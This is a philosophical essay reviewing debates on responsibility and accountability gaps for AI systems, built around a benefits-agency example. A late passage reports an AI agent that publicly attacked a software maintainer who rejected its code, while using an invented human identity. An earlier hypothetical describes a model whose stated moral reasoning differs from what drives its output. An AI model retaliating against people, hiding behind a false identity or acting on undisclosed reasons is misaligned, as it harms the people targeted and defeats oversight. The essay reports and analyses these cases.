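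List tests for these conditions by asking whether we have good explanatory reasons to see a system as a choosing agent. We could say that a thermostat "believes" the room is too cold and "wants" it warmer, but a mechanical description explains its behaviour just as well. List says the same of a chess computer, which we can describe as following a fixed rule from each position to the next. We should ascribe free will only where describing a system as making choices is clearly better, as it is for people and may be for some complex AI systems.

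List argues that even a deterministic program can have alternatives, because what is possible depends on the level of description. A complete account of the computer's circuits may leave only one next step, but an account of its goals and beliefs may leave several open, since many different circuit states could underlie the same goals and beliefs. Critics of free will might object that these options merely reflect detail we have left out. List answers that economics, history and law also explain human choices at the level of goals and beliefs, so anyone who makes this objection should be equally sceptical that people have alternatives.

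List also denies that free will requires unpredictability. Friends can predict that someone who dislikes alcohol will order a soft drink, but the order is still a free choice. This matters for Matthias's argument because the learning machines he describes do things their makers could not have foreseen. If that reduces the makers' control, it does not follow that the machine has gained any, since a fair die is also unpredictable and has no control over how it lands.

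By List's test, the benefits system probably lacks free will. It turns a file into an estimate, and we can explain its output as a statistical calculation without mentioning choices. A more complex system might ask for missing documents, telephone the doctor's surgery and decide whether a case can wait. If we could explain its behaviour only by treating it as pursuing goals, List would allow that it might have free will.

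Even then, the elaborate benefits system would not yet be a candidate for moral responsibility. List holds that a responsible agent needs free will but must also be a moral agent, with a capacity for moral cognition. Great apes plausibly have free will in List's sense but largely lack that capacity. The benefits system could likewise be very good at reducing the backlog without any understanding of why it is wrong to take money from someone entitled to it.

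In earlier work on whether organised groups can be responsible, List and Philip Pettit set out three conditions for being fit to be held responsible. Dai (2024), in *Beyond Personhood*, applies them to AI. The agent must face a choice between options that are good or bad, right or wrong. It must also have the understanding and evidence to judge those options, and the control to choose between them. Dai accepts that current or future systems may be able to represent complex moral judgements, but argues that they fall short on control, because an agent must be able to act on its judgement. For example, a language model might write a paragraph about the cruelty of cutting off a sick woman's income, but base the score it sends to the caseworker on something else.

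Dai's objection is strong against systems of that kind, but it depends on how they work. Researchers could test whether a system's moral judgements affect its recommendations, and a later system might pass. List expects that AI systems with free will may eventually become candidates for moral responsibility. Some philosophers would also require the system to have something at stake in being wrong.

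### Accountability without responsibility

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, think we can call a machine a moral agent without asking whether it has free will or a mind. They define an agent as something interactive (it changes in response to a stimulus), autonomous (it can change without one) and adaptable (it can alter the rules by which it changes). Whether a thing has these features depends on the "level of abstraction", meaning which of its observable features we choose to describe. An agent is a moral agent if it can perform good or evil actions. It is good if all its actions respect a certain threshold, and evil if any action violates it.

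For Floridi and Sanders, an agent can be accountable for an evil act, as its source, without being responsible for it. Unlike accountability in Bovens's sense, this does not involve a tribunal or an audit office. In *A Study and Evaluation of the Mindless Morality Theory*, Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri (2026) explain how the criteria of interactivity, autonomy and adaptability apply to familiar objects. A stone meets none of them, a pendulum is only autonomous, and a thermostat is interactive and adaptable but not autonomous. A program that screens job applicants' CVs can meet all three, so a benefits system that kept learning from caseworkers' decisions might too.

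This view has practical appeal. Suppose the agency allows its system to wrongly stop at most one payment per thousand files, and an audit finds that it wrongly stops three. The agency can judge the system bad and withdraw it at once, without first finding a guilty employee or resolving philosophical disagreements about machine minds.

This kind of accountability also allows us to monitor the system, retrain it, restrict it to simple cases or switch it off. But the system doesn't have to deserve any of this, just as the scanner doesn't have to deserve being inspected, repaired, restricted to typed pages or thrown away.

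The claimant may also want to ask the system why it stopped her money. A program could generate a reply worded as a justification or an excuse, but this would be an answer in Gardner's sense only if the system had acted for the reasons it gave and had been able to recognise them as good or bad reasons for treating her that way. She also couldn't expect a sincere apology from a system that didn't understand what it had done. Whatever we call the system, the people who chose the threshold of one in a thousand are still answerable for it, and she could ask them why it wasn't one in ten thousand.

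Some philosophers reject the separation of accountability from responsibility. *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency* treats them as the same thing, so an agent is morally responsible under any moral standards that apply to its behaviour. *Structural ethics* (Brey, 2014) describes what it calls the standard conception, in which moral agents can reason morally, and we expect them to behave morally and hold them accountable when they don't. Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri object that Floridi and Sanders's criteria describe behaviour rather than action. A system that makes hiring decisions or medical diagnoses can have grave moral consequences without understanding justice or harm.

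According to Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri, Floridi replies that we have no sure access to anyone's mental states except perhaps our own, so we should not make moral agency depend on them. This argument has some force against a demand for proof of inner experience, but less against List's requirement of moral cognition, because there can be outward evidence of moral cognition. If the caseworker rejects a recommendation after noticing the consultant's letter, and explains that the claimant is entitled to the money, we have good evidence that she understands what is at stake. We could look for similar evidence in a machine.

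The dispute is partly about words. If a "moral agent" is a source of good and bad effects that we should watch and correct, the benefits system can be one, but calling it one would not fill a responsibility gap. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) criticizes Floridi and Sanders for not looking deeply into whether a program that rewrites itself could free its designer from responsibility. Their criteria alone don't settle this, because a system could be the source of an evil act whether its designer was entirely to blame or blameless. Legal personhood might give the claimant something to sue, but it would not make the system better able to answer her.

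### Do people blame machines?

Many people seem willing to blame a robot. In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) recruited 614 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid tasks, and kept 513 after excluding those who failed an attention check or answered too fast. Each participant read one of twelve versions of a story in which "Jarvis" uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater, with about 43 participants per version. Jarvis was a human employee, a company, or a robot with artificial intelligence "who can take his own decisions", and either knew about the pollution or did not. The weather was either dry, so that many people fell seriously ill, or rainy, so that nobody did.

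Participants rated on seven-point scales how wrong Jarvis's action was and how much blame Jarvis deserved. Knowledge had by far the largest effect on both, accounting for about 19% of the variation in wrongness ratings and 22% in blame ratings after setting aside the effects of the other factors. Whether Jarvis was a human, a company or a robot did not significantly affect wrongness ratings and accounted for about 4% of the variation in blame ratings. Participants blamed the robot somewhat less than the human in three of the four combinations of knowledge and outcome.

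Stuart and Kneer expected people to hesitate to say that a robot knows anything. They offered participants milder wording, such as that Jarvis "had information" about the pollution, or "knew" about it, with "knew" in quotation marks. Participants did not favour the milder wording for the robot any more than for the human or the company.

To the researchers' surprise, participants blamed the robot less when people fell ill than when nobody did, whereas people tend to blame humans more when outcomes are worse. Stuart and Kneer favour the explanation that, after a real harm, people look for a human who is really responsible. However, the evidence for the reversal is weak. The effect was barely statistically significant when the robot knew about the pollution (p = 0.047) and not significant when it didn't (p = 0.078). The explanation is also untested, because the questions were all about Jarvis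 and gave participants no way to blame the robot's manufacturer or the farming company.

Stuart and Kneer accept that their results do not show whether machines are proper objects of blame, though they think widespread blame could acquire moral and legal significance even if it were mistaken. They also told participants that the robot could make its own decisions and, in half the versions of the story, that it knew about the pollution. Philosophers dispute whether machines can do either. Participants who accepted the story and blamed the robot were judging an imaginary machine that may have had both control and knowledge, so their ratings can't show that the benefits system has either.

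A follower of Strawson might give these ratings more weight because, on that view, our practices of blaming determine who is responsible. But those practices involve more than a first reaction. We expect people we blame to offer excuses, apologise or change their ways, and we usually stop blaming someone, such as a very young child, once we realise they could not have understood what they were doing. Ratings on a seven-point scale do not measure whether participants would still blame the robot after learning that it could do none of these things.

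## Are the people who build and deploy the system responsible after all?

Matthias and Sparrow base their arguments on people's lack of control over a machine once it is running. Many of their critics answer that people had control earlier, when they decided to run it. Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, imagines an engineer who builds an autonomous vehicle alone and sends it out, knowing that she cannot control it or predict what it will do. She makes no effort to find or reduce the risks, and the vehicle injures some bystanders. Königs argues that she is clearly responsible because it was careless to send the vehicle out.

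Königs defines a responsibility gap as a case where nobody is responsible for what an autonomous system does, and the system's autonomy is the reason. So there is no gap if somebody was negligent, reckless or malicious. This excludes the benefits office with the ninety-second quota, if the manager should have known better. Königs challenges those who believe in the gap to describe conduct that would be blameworthy if it led an ordinary machine to cause harm, but blameless if it led an autonomous machine to cause the same harm. He thinks nobody has done so clearly.

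Someone who believes in responsibility gaps could answer by comparing the machine with the person it replaced. A caseworker who overlooks a consultant's letter at the top of a file is careless, and the mistake is their fault. When a system makes the same mistake by giving the letter too little weight, the system is not careless, and if its developer tested it as well as anyone could, nobody is at fault. Königs distrusts such comparisons because whether the imagined human would be responsible depends on details that we make up. That is a fair warning, but the details in this example are ordinary.

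### Tracing the harm to the decision to deploy

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook, defends tracing with the example of a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and seriously injures a cyclist. She had no control over the car then, but she knew she might have a seizure, could weigh that risk against her wish to drive, and chose to drive. The chapter treats the owner of a self-driving car and the commander who deploys an autonomous weapon in the same way. They can't know when or where an accident will happen, but they know, or should know, that such cars may hit cyclists and such weapons may kill civilians. Sparrow compared autonomous weapons to child soldiers to show how there can be no one to hold responsible. The chapter uses the same comparison to argue the opposite, since most of us would blame the officer who armed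 the child.

The epilepsy example is less convincing if the driver has been careful. Suppose she has had no seizures for ten years, her doctor has declared her fit to drive, and she is taking a sick neighbour to hospital. She still knows there is a small risk, but it is no longer obvious that she deserves punishment if a seizure causes a fatal crash. According to the chapter, people who take a risk accept that they may face a penalty if the harm occurs. Taken literally, this would mean that every motorist could be punished after any accident, because all motorists know that cars kill people.

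To blame someone, then, we need to find an earlier choice that was itself wrong, such as the one a drunk driver makes. But in the careful version of the benefits case, everyone involved did their job properly. Suppose also that the system makes fewer mistakes than the caseworkers made without it, and that the agency offers a quick appeal. We can trace the woman's loss to the decision to deploy the system, but that decision was reasonable. The handbook chapter concedes that a gap may remain where nobody could have foreseen the consequences. The careful benefits case is harder to resolve by tracing, because everyone foresaw that some claimants would wrongly lose their payments, and it was still reasonable to deploy the system.

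Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, asks to whom we can attribute the harm in such cases and whether that person is to blame for it. She argues that deploying an autonomous system is a form of delegation. A washing machine carries out decisions that people have already made about temperature and spin, whereas an autonomous system makes some of the decisions itself. A boss who asks an assistant to arrange a meeting gives up control over how the assistant does it. Since giving up control is part of delegating, a lack of control does not excuse the person who delegates.

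In Porter's account, we can attribute the result to the person who delegated the task as if she had acted personally, because she started the task, authorised the delegate and let the delegate take her place. Starting something is not enough by itself. For example, someone who organises a cricket match is not responsible when the ball knocks out a fielder.

Porter argues that people delegate to an AI system at three levels: the user hands over the task, regulators approve the system, and engineers set its limits. These people escape blame for an unforeseen harm only if they meet three conditions. They must not have been negligent. They must have considered whether the risk was fair, including whether the people exposed to it also stood to benefit. And the purpose of the deployment must have been good enough to justify the risk. If they meet all three, nobody is to blame, but they are still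 responsible in the sense that the harm is attributable to them.

One of Porter's examples is a care home that uses robots to help residents stand up. Gerontologists and physical therapists helped develop the robots, which spare the staff exhausting work. A resident called Tom expresses his preferences in an unusual way while a lawnmower is running outside, and the combination makes the robot pull too hard, wrenching his shoulders and wrists. If the home, the regulators and the engineers weighed the risks properly, they probably meet her conditions, so Tom can attribute his injury to them but can't blame them for it.

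Matthias could accept that result and still say there is a gap, since he was asking whom we can justly hold responsible, and Porter's answer for Tom is a group of people who did nothing wrong. The comparison with delegation may even help Matthias. When a careful boss delegates to a competent assistant who then does something careless, we mostly blame the assistant, but if the delegate is a robot, there is nobody in the assistant's position to blame.

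### Too many people to answer for it

Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* (2024) that harm caused by AI leaves us with an abundance of responsible people. He had earlier assumed, for the sake of argument, that responsibility gaps exist, and asked whether people could close them at will. His 2024 argument relies on what he calls strict moral answerability. A person is answerable for a harm, even if she was not at fault, when she caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against harm of that type. The word "strict" comes from the law, where a strictly liable company must pay however careful it was. A strictly answerable person can still avoid blame by showing that she took care.

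Kiener's main example, from the philosopher Bernard Williams, is a lorry driver who runs over a child through sheer bad luck. The driver caused the death, and all drivers must guard against accidents, so the parents may demand that he answer for it. He can answer simply that he did his best and that what happened was beyond his control. He may also owe them an apology. Other philosophers, including David Shoemaker, deny that the driver is answerable, because the death reflects no judgement of his. The driver endorses no reason for hitting a child, and he has no reason to drive differently in future.

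Kiener's argument builds on John Gardner's claim that when we fail to act on a reason, it remains as a reason to do the next best thing. A parent who cannot take the children to the beach today should take them tomorrow, make it up to them in some other way, or at least apologise. The lorry driver took every precaution, but the precautions failed to prevent the death. If he dismissed it as bad luck that had nothing to do with him, he would insult the family. By answering for the death, he recognises that it connects him to them and gives them a claim on him. Kiener offers this as the best explanation of what the driver owes the family, but admits that the argument is not conclusive. Someone might explain the same duties by ordinary decency, without calling the driver responsible.

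To apply this to AI, Kiener imagines a self-driving car that crashes in fog. Carol designed its software, which sometimes mistakes a brief gap in the fog for a clear road and speeds up. Dan, the owner, fitted tyres that save fuel but grip less well. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone. Kiener holds Carol and Dan each answerable for the whole crash, because sharing responsibility among more people does not reduce each person's responsibility. The designer of a backup system is not answerable if the system would have caused the crash but Dan's settings caused it first. But testers, regulators, interface designers, safety consultants and executives may all have contributed to a crash that they had a duty to guard against. A small contribution can make the duty to answer less pressing but does not remove it.

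This leads to a dilemma, because making everyone answer is impractical and picking out a few people is arbitrary and unjust. Kiener thinks "dilemma" describes the problem better than "gap", because it makes clear that we should work on finding a feasible and fair way of calling people to answer.

Sparrow wanted someone to answer to the relatives, and a commander who came forward to explain why he had used the autonomous aircraft would give them some of this. But Sparrow also wanted someone who could justly stand trial. Matthias's programmer can already give the kind of answer that Kiener asks for, by explaining that her algorithm was sound. Matthias took this excuse to be the reason for the gap.

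Kiener replies that a gap exists only where responsibility is both needed and missing. No human is responsible for the movements of the planets, but nobody thinks that this is a gap. He doubts that we would still need blame if we had a workable and fair practice of answering for harm, except where an inquiry found somebody at fault. He challenges believers in the gap to say what else blame would add. It might add little for the benefits claimant if she got her money back, an apology and an assurance that the agency had changed something. It is harder to believe that explanations from people who had all done their best would satisfy the relatives of soldiers bombed after laying down their weapons.

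This kind of answerability also leaves open much of what Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call the moral accountability gap. The developer and the caseworker can each answer for their own part and still be unable to explain why the system recommended stopping this woman's payment.

### From responsibility gaps to control gaps

A more radical reply is that the concept of a responsibility gap contradicts itself. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, define a gap as a case where an artificial agent did something for which blame is fitting, but no human is to blame. They argue that if blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame someone, and that nobody can have a reason to do the impossible. They conclude that whenever blame is fitting, it is possible to blame someone, so there can't be a gap.

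This works only against definitions that require blame to be fitting. Königs's definition is consistent, because it requires only that nobody is responsible and that the system's autonomy is the reason. Danaher's retribution gap is also consistent, because people can want to punish someone when nobody deserves it. Gardner's point about the next best thing suggests another reply. If we had reason to blame someone but found nobody to blame, that reason might survive as a reason to hold a public inquiry or apologise to the victim. Veluwenkamp (2025), in *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, still calls the current concept defective, but proposes replacing it with two more precise ones, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments".

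Veluwenkamp and Hindriks also explain why people might see gaps that aren't there. Sometimes a bad outcome is nobody's fault, and sometimes the people closest to it have an excuse but others are indirectly to blame. For example, if a factory machine injures a worker because the safety officers failed to install a guard, the machine's operators have an excuse but the safety officers don't. Designers, manufacturers and regulators can be indirectly to blame in the same way for what an autonomous machine does. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks call such people "enablers".

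Veluwenkamp and Hindriks also accuse Sparrow of an "anthropomorphic mistake" for pointing out that a human who did what his imaginary aircraft does would face a war crimes charge. They think we should compare a machine that lacks moral understanding with a young child, whom we would not blame. This is a good reason not to blame the aircraft, but Sparrow doesn't blame it either. He objects that an army has handed a machine a decision for which it could once have put a person on trial.

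The real problem, according to Veluwenkamp and Hindriks, is a "control gap", in which an agent's causal control falls short of the moral control it should have or emulate. An agent has causal control if it performed the action or caused the outcome. It has moral control if it can recognise moral reasons and act on them. A machine without moral understanding may emulate moral control by behaving as if it responded to such reasons.

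The definition is awkward because causing something and responding to moral reasons can't be measured on the same scale. In practice, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks use risk as the test: an agent has a control gap exactly when it poses a morally unacceptable risk to others. A drunk driver has a control gap, but a sober driver who has an accident because the sun is in her eyes does not. The standard may be higher for machines than for people, so a machine that makes fewer mistakes than a human is not necessarily acceptable.

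The benefits system has causal control over payments because its recommendations help to stop them. To emulate moral control, it might have to treat a consultant's letter as a strong reason to continue a payment, and refer doubtful cases to someone with time to read them. If it can't do this and therefore poses too great a risk, it has a control gap even when it harms nobody.

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks argue for a "duty of moral control" to prevent or close such gaps. This is a second-order duty to ensure that an agent is able to fulfil its other duties. For a machine, it falls on the enablers. They can improve the machine's control, for example by enabling operators to intervene effectively, or reduce the control it needs by adding safety barriers or restricting its use, as when regulators keep drones away from built-up areas. The benefits agency could continue every payment until the claimant's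 appeal is over, so that a wrong recommendation would do much less damage.

An advantage of this approach is that the agency can use it to decide what to do before anyone loses money. But Veluwenkamp and Hindriks assume that any control gap in a machine results from a failure by its enablers. Suppose the system is dangerously unreliable for people with a rare illness, and no reasonable test would have revealed this. The risk is unacceptable, so there is a control gap, but the enablers have an excuse because they could not reasonably have known. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks could say that nobody is to blame, but then they would agree with Matthias about the case and differ only over what to call it.

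### Would a gap matter?

Königs doubts that responsibility gaps would do much harm even if they exist. One worry is that people will take less care if nobody can justly blame them. He replies that a gap never protects careless people, so developers who cut corners may still justly face blame, punishment or a demand for compensation. This is right in principle, but the prospect of this will make developers careful only if others can detect carelessness. A developer that skipped its tests will probably say that nobody could have foreseen the error, and the claimant may be unable to prove otherwise.

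Sparrow worried about disrespect for the dead. Königs replies that a state could show respect for enemies killed by autonomous weapons by building monuments or observing a minute's silence, and that saving a life matters more than expressing respect. The handbook chapter similarly says that a funeral can recognise a person's worth without holding anyone responsible, and that engineers can often stop a system from repeating a mistake without anyone being punished. But the relatives would not learn from a monument or a funeral who was responsible for the death and why.

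In *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"* (2025), Champagne objects that it makes no sense to accept that responsibility gaps exist and be indifferent to them, just as it makes no sense to speak of calamities that don't bother anyone. Königs had anticipated part of this objection. He would say that there are no gaps if a "gap" means that responsibility is absent where there ought to be some, so they disagree partly about what the word means.

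Gogoshin (2024), in *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*, accepts that gaps arise but denies that they threaten anything we should care about. In Gogoshin's view, the main purposes of holding people responsible are to encourage responsible behaviour, which reduces harm, and to get people to repair the harm they do. Blame often serves these purposes badly. A driver who keeps to the speed limit only to avoid a fine has not learned to care about pedestrians. Research that Gogoshin cites suggests that blame can make it harder for people who misuse drugs to change their behaviour. Wrongdoers with few resources may be unable to make the amends that others expect, and then face more blame for failing.

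Gogoshin borrows an example from the philosopher Bruce Waller as evidence that we can do without blame. In its early years, Toyota punished assembly-line workers for mistakes, so the workers hid small problems until they became big ones. The company later began to welcome reports of problems and look for their deeper causes, and its cars became known for their quality. Waller says errors in air traffic control also fell dramatically after a similar change. These examples make it plausible that a caseworker would report a faulty recommendation sooner if she did not fear punishment. But Toyota also started to treat its workers as experts and listen to their ideas, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from dropping blame.

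Gogoshin proposes that everyone with a legitimate stake in an AI system should help control its use from the start. They would need to know what the system does, how often it makes mistakes and how serious they are. Their consent would depend on how necessary the system is and how far it serves the public interest. They could then accept its mistakes as a downside of progress and treat them as a chance to improve it. In the benefits case, organisations representing disabled people might be able to reject the system or insist on a better appeals process.

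This would give claimants more than they have now, but it doesn't remove the need for blame. An agency might hide the true error rate from the people whose consent it needs, which would give them good reason to blame it. Unlike a Toyota worker, a claimant is harmed by the mistakes and may never have agreed to the system herself. Gogoshin's criticisms of blame apply just as much to offices without computers, so they give someone who thinks it matters that we can blame a drunk driver no special reason to be relaxed about AI.

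### Where the sides still disagree

In another of Porter's examples, a woman called Jacinta is riding to the supermarket in her self-driving car. Shadows from the trees make the sensors slow to detect a small child who has run into the road. The car prompts Jacinta to take over too late, and it injures the child. If the car's overall risk was acceptable, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks would call this an accident for which nobody is to blame. On the handbook chapter's account, Jacinta would be responsible because she knew that such cars can hit people. Under Porter's conditions, she could be blameworthy even if she was not negligent, since convenience and a delight in new technology may not justify the risk. That seems harsh if Jacinta would have posed a greater risk by driving herself, though Porter thinks it matters that the risk comes from a machine.

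In the careful version of the benefits case, none of these writers has an obvious person to blame. Kiener would say that many people owe the claimant an answer, and Porter would say that her loss is attributable to those who chose to delegate. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks would call the loss an accident if the risk was acceptable. For Matthias, it could be a responsibility gap. More facts about the office would not settle their disagreement, which is about whether the claimant is entitled to anything more than an answer and her money. Oimann and Tollon suggest that a key open question in the wider debate is how much weight to give reactions such as resentment.

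The disagreement is sharpest over Sparrow's aircraft. Suppose autonomous aircraft killed fewer surrendering soldiers than human pilots do, and their makers and commanders had taken every reasonable precaution. Königs thinks more ethical conduct on the battlefield could be a weighty reason to use such weapons, even if nobody is responsible for some of the deaths. Sparrow could still object that nobody would stand trial for the surrendering soldiers the aircraft did kill.

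## How does accountability get lost among many people and systems?

In one version of the benefits case, everyone made a small mistake. The developer buried a known weakness in its documentation, for example, and the caseworker skipped a page. Nobody has a complete excuse, so this is not a responsibility gap of Matthias's kind, but a tribunal may still be unable to get a proper answer from any of them.

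Accountability was getting lost in governments before they had computers. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, calls this the problem of many hands: many officials contribute to a decision in different ways, so it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible. People often blame either whoever is at the top or the organisation as a whole, and Thompson thinks both responses distort the idea of responsibility. In the benefits case, the head of the agency may never have heard of the weakness, and blaming "the agency" would treat the manager who set the quota the same as a colleague who argued against it.

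Thompson would instead judge each official by what they contributed and whether they acted voluntarily. The caseworker could offer an excuse on either point, saying that a colleague would have approved the file anyway or that the quota gave her no real choice.

To judge people one by one, a tribunal has to find out who did what. In 1996 Helen Nissenbaum warned that computers make this harder and named four barriers to accountability: many hands, "bugs", blaming the computer, and ownership without liability. Cooper, Laufer, Nissenbaum and colleagues (2022) apply these barriers to machine learning in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*.

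### Four barriers in a modern supply chain

Suppose the agency replaces its system with one based on a large language model. A developer trains the general-purpose model, an integrator adapts it to assess medical letters, the agency deploys it and the caseworker uses it. One claimant's consultant writes that there will be "no further treatment", because none would help. The system treats the phrase as a sign of recovery and recommends stopping the payment, and the caseworker approves the recommendation.

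Nissenbaum found that responsibility for software is spread across "many hands" at four levels. First, nobody in a software company makes all the decisions about a product. Second, different teams write different parts of it, and some parts come from other companies. Third, the finished program depends on other programs, which may be unreliable. Fourth, a fault may lie in the hardware, or in the way hardware and software fit together.

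Machine learning adds people at each level. Some define the task, others collect data, choose a type of model and train many versions of it, and others monitor the released version. Cooper and colleagues point out that an integrator who starts from another company's trained model also inherits the work of everyone at that company who contributed to it. The misread letter might result from the developer's training data, the integrator's choice of test cases, or the agency's decision not to supply the claimant's medical history. The developer can say that it sold a general-purpose product, and the integrator can say that it relied on the developer. The developer may deserve part of the blame if it never made clear what the model was suitable for. Cooper and colleagues nevertheless regard tracing such harms as a solvable technical problem.

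It may also be unclear who is entitled to an explanation. If the system misreads letters about arthritis more often than other letters, everyone with arthritis has faced a higher risk of losing payments, but only some have lost them. The integrator might owe an explanation to the whole group or only to those who lost payments.

By "bugs", Nissenbaum meant errors that programmers treat as a natural hazard of writing software. What counts as unavoidable changes over time, since a new debugging tool can make it careless to miss an error that was once hard to catch. Machine learning has made it more plausible to excuse errors as unavoidable, because even a very good statistical model makes some. Cooper and colleagues imagine a program that detects skin cancer with 94% accuracy. If it misses a tumour, its makers can say that they expected some mistakes. If its accuracy later falls well below 94%,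 they can call this a bug instead of admitting that they tested it badly. The integrator could say much the same about the misread letter. But citing the accuracy figure doesn't explain why anyone thought 94% was good enough, or why there was no second check for the remaining 6%.

People can also blame the computer, which Nissenbaum compares to blaming the bullet in a shooting. More subtly, they can blame chance. The order in which a tumour-detection program receives its training examples can noticeably affect its performance, so a developer might blame a missed tumour on chance. But the developer chose to release that version of the program and could have compared it with others.

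Ownership without liability means a company keeps its rights over software while disclaiming responsibility for what the software does. The model developer's terms of service might put all the risk on its customers. The integrator might refuse to let the tribunal's expert examine the system by claiming it is a trade secret. Companies can also blame the user, as Cooper and colleagues say happened after accidents involving Tesla's Autopilot driving feature. In the benefits office, they could blame the caseworker who uses the system.

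Cooper and colleagues attribute these barriers to the way companies produce and sell software and to the mystique around computers, not to anything essential to software. As evidence that the barriers can weaken, they cite research on algorithmic fairness. Computer scientists could have excused discriminatory errors as bugs or as inherent to machine learning, but many came to expect developers to correct them. This changed what counts as an acceptable excuse, but it is weaker evidence about accountability in Bovens's sense, because researchers can agree that developers should correct unfair errors even if no tribunal can make a particular developer explain one.

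### Can an arrangement make accountability impossible?

In *No One to Blame*, Nguyen and colleagues argue that some obstacles to accountability are more fundamental than Nissenbaum's barriers. They drew up a list of conditions that undermine accountability from 15 academic papers, which they found by screening 472 database results and following up citations. They then revised the list using interviews with 13 people with a technical background, such as AI engineers, seven with a legal background, and seven who worked on the relationship between AI and society. The interviewees had an average of six years' experience with AI.

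The resulting framework groups its 20 conditions into nine categories. It splits the problem of many hands into several mechanisms, including diffusion within an organisation, diffusion between organisations, and "recursive diffusion", in which AI agents create further agents. Other conditions concern time. A system may work faster than anyone can check it, or oversight may decay as developers leave and the model changes. In "nominal responsibility", the person formally in charge has no authority to intervene. In "discursive insulation", describing AI as inevitable or too complex to govern protects those responsible.

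Nguyen and colleagues also looked for passages describing how one category of conditions leads to another, and kept eight links, each supported by at least three passages. For example, when companies protect trade secrets, their systems become harder to understand and therefore harder to oversee. Long supply chains give each company more opportunities to blame another, which one machine-learning engineer compared to Boeing blaming a supplier for a faulty part. These links usefully extend Nissenbaum's list, because removing one barrier may achieve little if another keeps recreating it.

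Nguyen and colleagues draw on the philosopher John Searle to explain why they call unaccountability "constitutive". Someone can be a company director only under rules that create the position and determine who can hold it, so knowing how to run a company isn't enough. Similarly, institutions give the status of being accountable to those they expect to explain their conduct, submit to judgement and face consequences. In some arrangements, nobody available can fill this role. Nguyen and colleagues say that such an arrangement does more than cause accountability to fail, because the relationship between actor and forum cannot exist without someone in that role.

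They place the conditions on a continuum. An organisation can address some with existing measures, such as naming the person responsible for each system. Most require new rules or different incentives, which people who benefit from the current ones may resist. No arrangement could remove the conditions at the far end, such as an AI system's inability to experience punishment or remorse.

Accountability is impossible in the strongest sense only under the conditions at the far end, which concern holding the AI system itself to account. One interviewee, a professor of computer science, observed that if a dog bites you, you sue its owner. Nobody can punish the software, but this leaves the benefits claimant without an answer only if the developer, the integrator and the agency all avoid giving one.

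Interviews are a good way to find out what happens inside organisations, but they can't establish that accountability is unachievable. Two conditions came only from the interviews, including practitioners' lack of contact with accountability standards, which a review of the standards themselves would never have revealed. An engineer can report that nobody in her company knew who was in charge of a model, but she can't know that every possible reorganisation would have failed, and interviewing another hundred engineers would not settle it. The constitutive claim depends on the argument about roles and capacities, and the interviews mainly supply examples.

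The interviews are also limited as evidence of how things usually work. Nguyen and colleagues conducted them for a broader project, so the questions were not designed to test these conditions. They recruited participants through LinkedIn and personal contacts. One researcher coded all the transcripts, though the others reviewed and discussed the codes. The researchers themselves say that the number of passages for each condition shows how much material supports it, not how common it is.

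Nguyen and colleagues also applied the framework to OpenClaw, open-source software for running AI agents. In February 2026 an OpenClaw agent submitted code to matplotlib, a popular library for drawing charts. When a maintainer rejected the code, the agent published a personal attack on him. The agent used an invented human identity, and for more than a week nobody could identify the person running it. The researchers detected 17 of their 20 conditions.

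That total is less informative than it looks, because three of the diagnostic questions are whether the actor is a legal person, has the characteristics of a natural person, and can understand or learn from consequences. An AI system would get much the same answers to these even if it were a hospital's scheduling software with excellent records and a named manager. The missing operator matters more, because without that person the maintainer had nobody to question. But this is also one of the easier conditions to fix, since a website could require people to register the agents they run.

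### Is this only an old problem with new machines?

If so much of the trouble comes from organisations, AI may not have created a distinctive responsibility gap. *Uncovering the Gap* (Llorca Albareda, 2024) argues that the gap is always one of two older problems, depending on how we think of the AI system. If the system isn't a moral agent, or is one that cannot be responsible, as Floridi and Sanders hold, the gap is a case of many hands. If it is a moral agent that can be responsible, we have to stop looking for responsible individuals and accept that collective agents can be responsible, as when people blame a company and not just its employees.

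A case involving only one person is a problem for the first half of this argument. Königs gives the example of an engineer who builds an autonomous vehicle alone. But suppose she tests it as well as anyone could, and it still injures somebody in a way that nobody could have foreseen. It is clear who did what, yet Matthias would still say that she lacked control and that nobody is responsible. He may be wrong, but we can't show this by sorting out the contributions of many people. Llorca Albareda could reply that nobody builds such a vehicle alone, because the chips, software and training data come from others. This is true of nearly every real system, but Matthias's argument would apply even if the engineer had made every part herself.

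The remedies also differ. Good records can largely solve a problem of many hands because they show who buried the warning and who skipped the page. In the careful version of the benefits case, even perfect records would show only that everyone did their job.

The other half of the disjunction needs a further step to reach collective agency. If an AI system were a responsible agent, we could presumably blame it as we would blame a person, without bringing in a collective. We would also need a reason to think that the system's agency is made up of the contributions of the people around it. But we don't have to settle what the system is before we hold an organisation responsible. The benefits agency can apologise, pay compensation and abolish the quota whether or not its software is an agent. Formal results about group decisions do, however, limit how far responsibility can always pass from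 members to a group.

Llorca Albareda more convincingly suggests that many supposed AI gaps are organisational problems. The argument also allows for differences from earlier technologies. People now have to answer for large databases and for the criteria they use in training, and AI systems are more numerous and widespread. A caseworker's mistaken idea about arthritis affects the files she handles, but the same mistake in a language model could affect every office that uses the model.

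### Whose choice does the system make?

Scale also creates a disagreement that better records would not resolve. Thoma's *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* treats AI systems that are not themselves responsible as "moral proxies", which make decisions on behalf of people. The moral proxy problem is determining whom a system represents. It might be the individual who would otherwise have made the decision, or a designer or regulator who controls thousands of such decisions at once.

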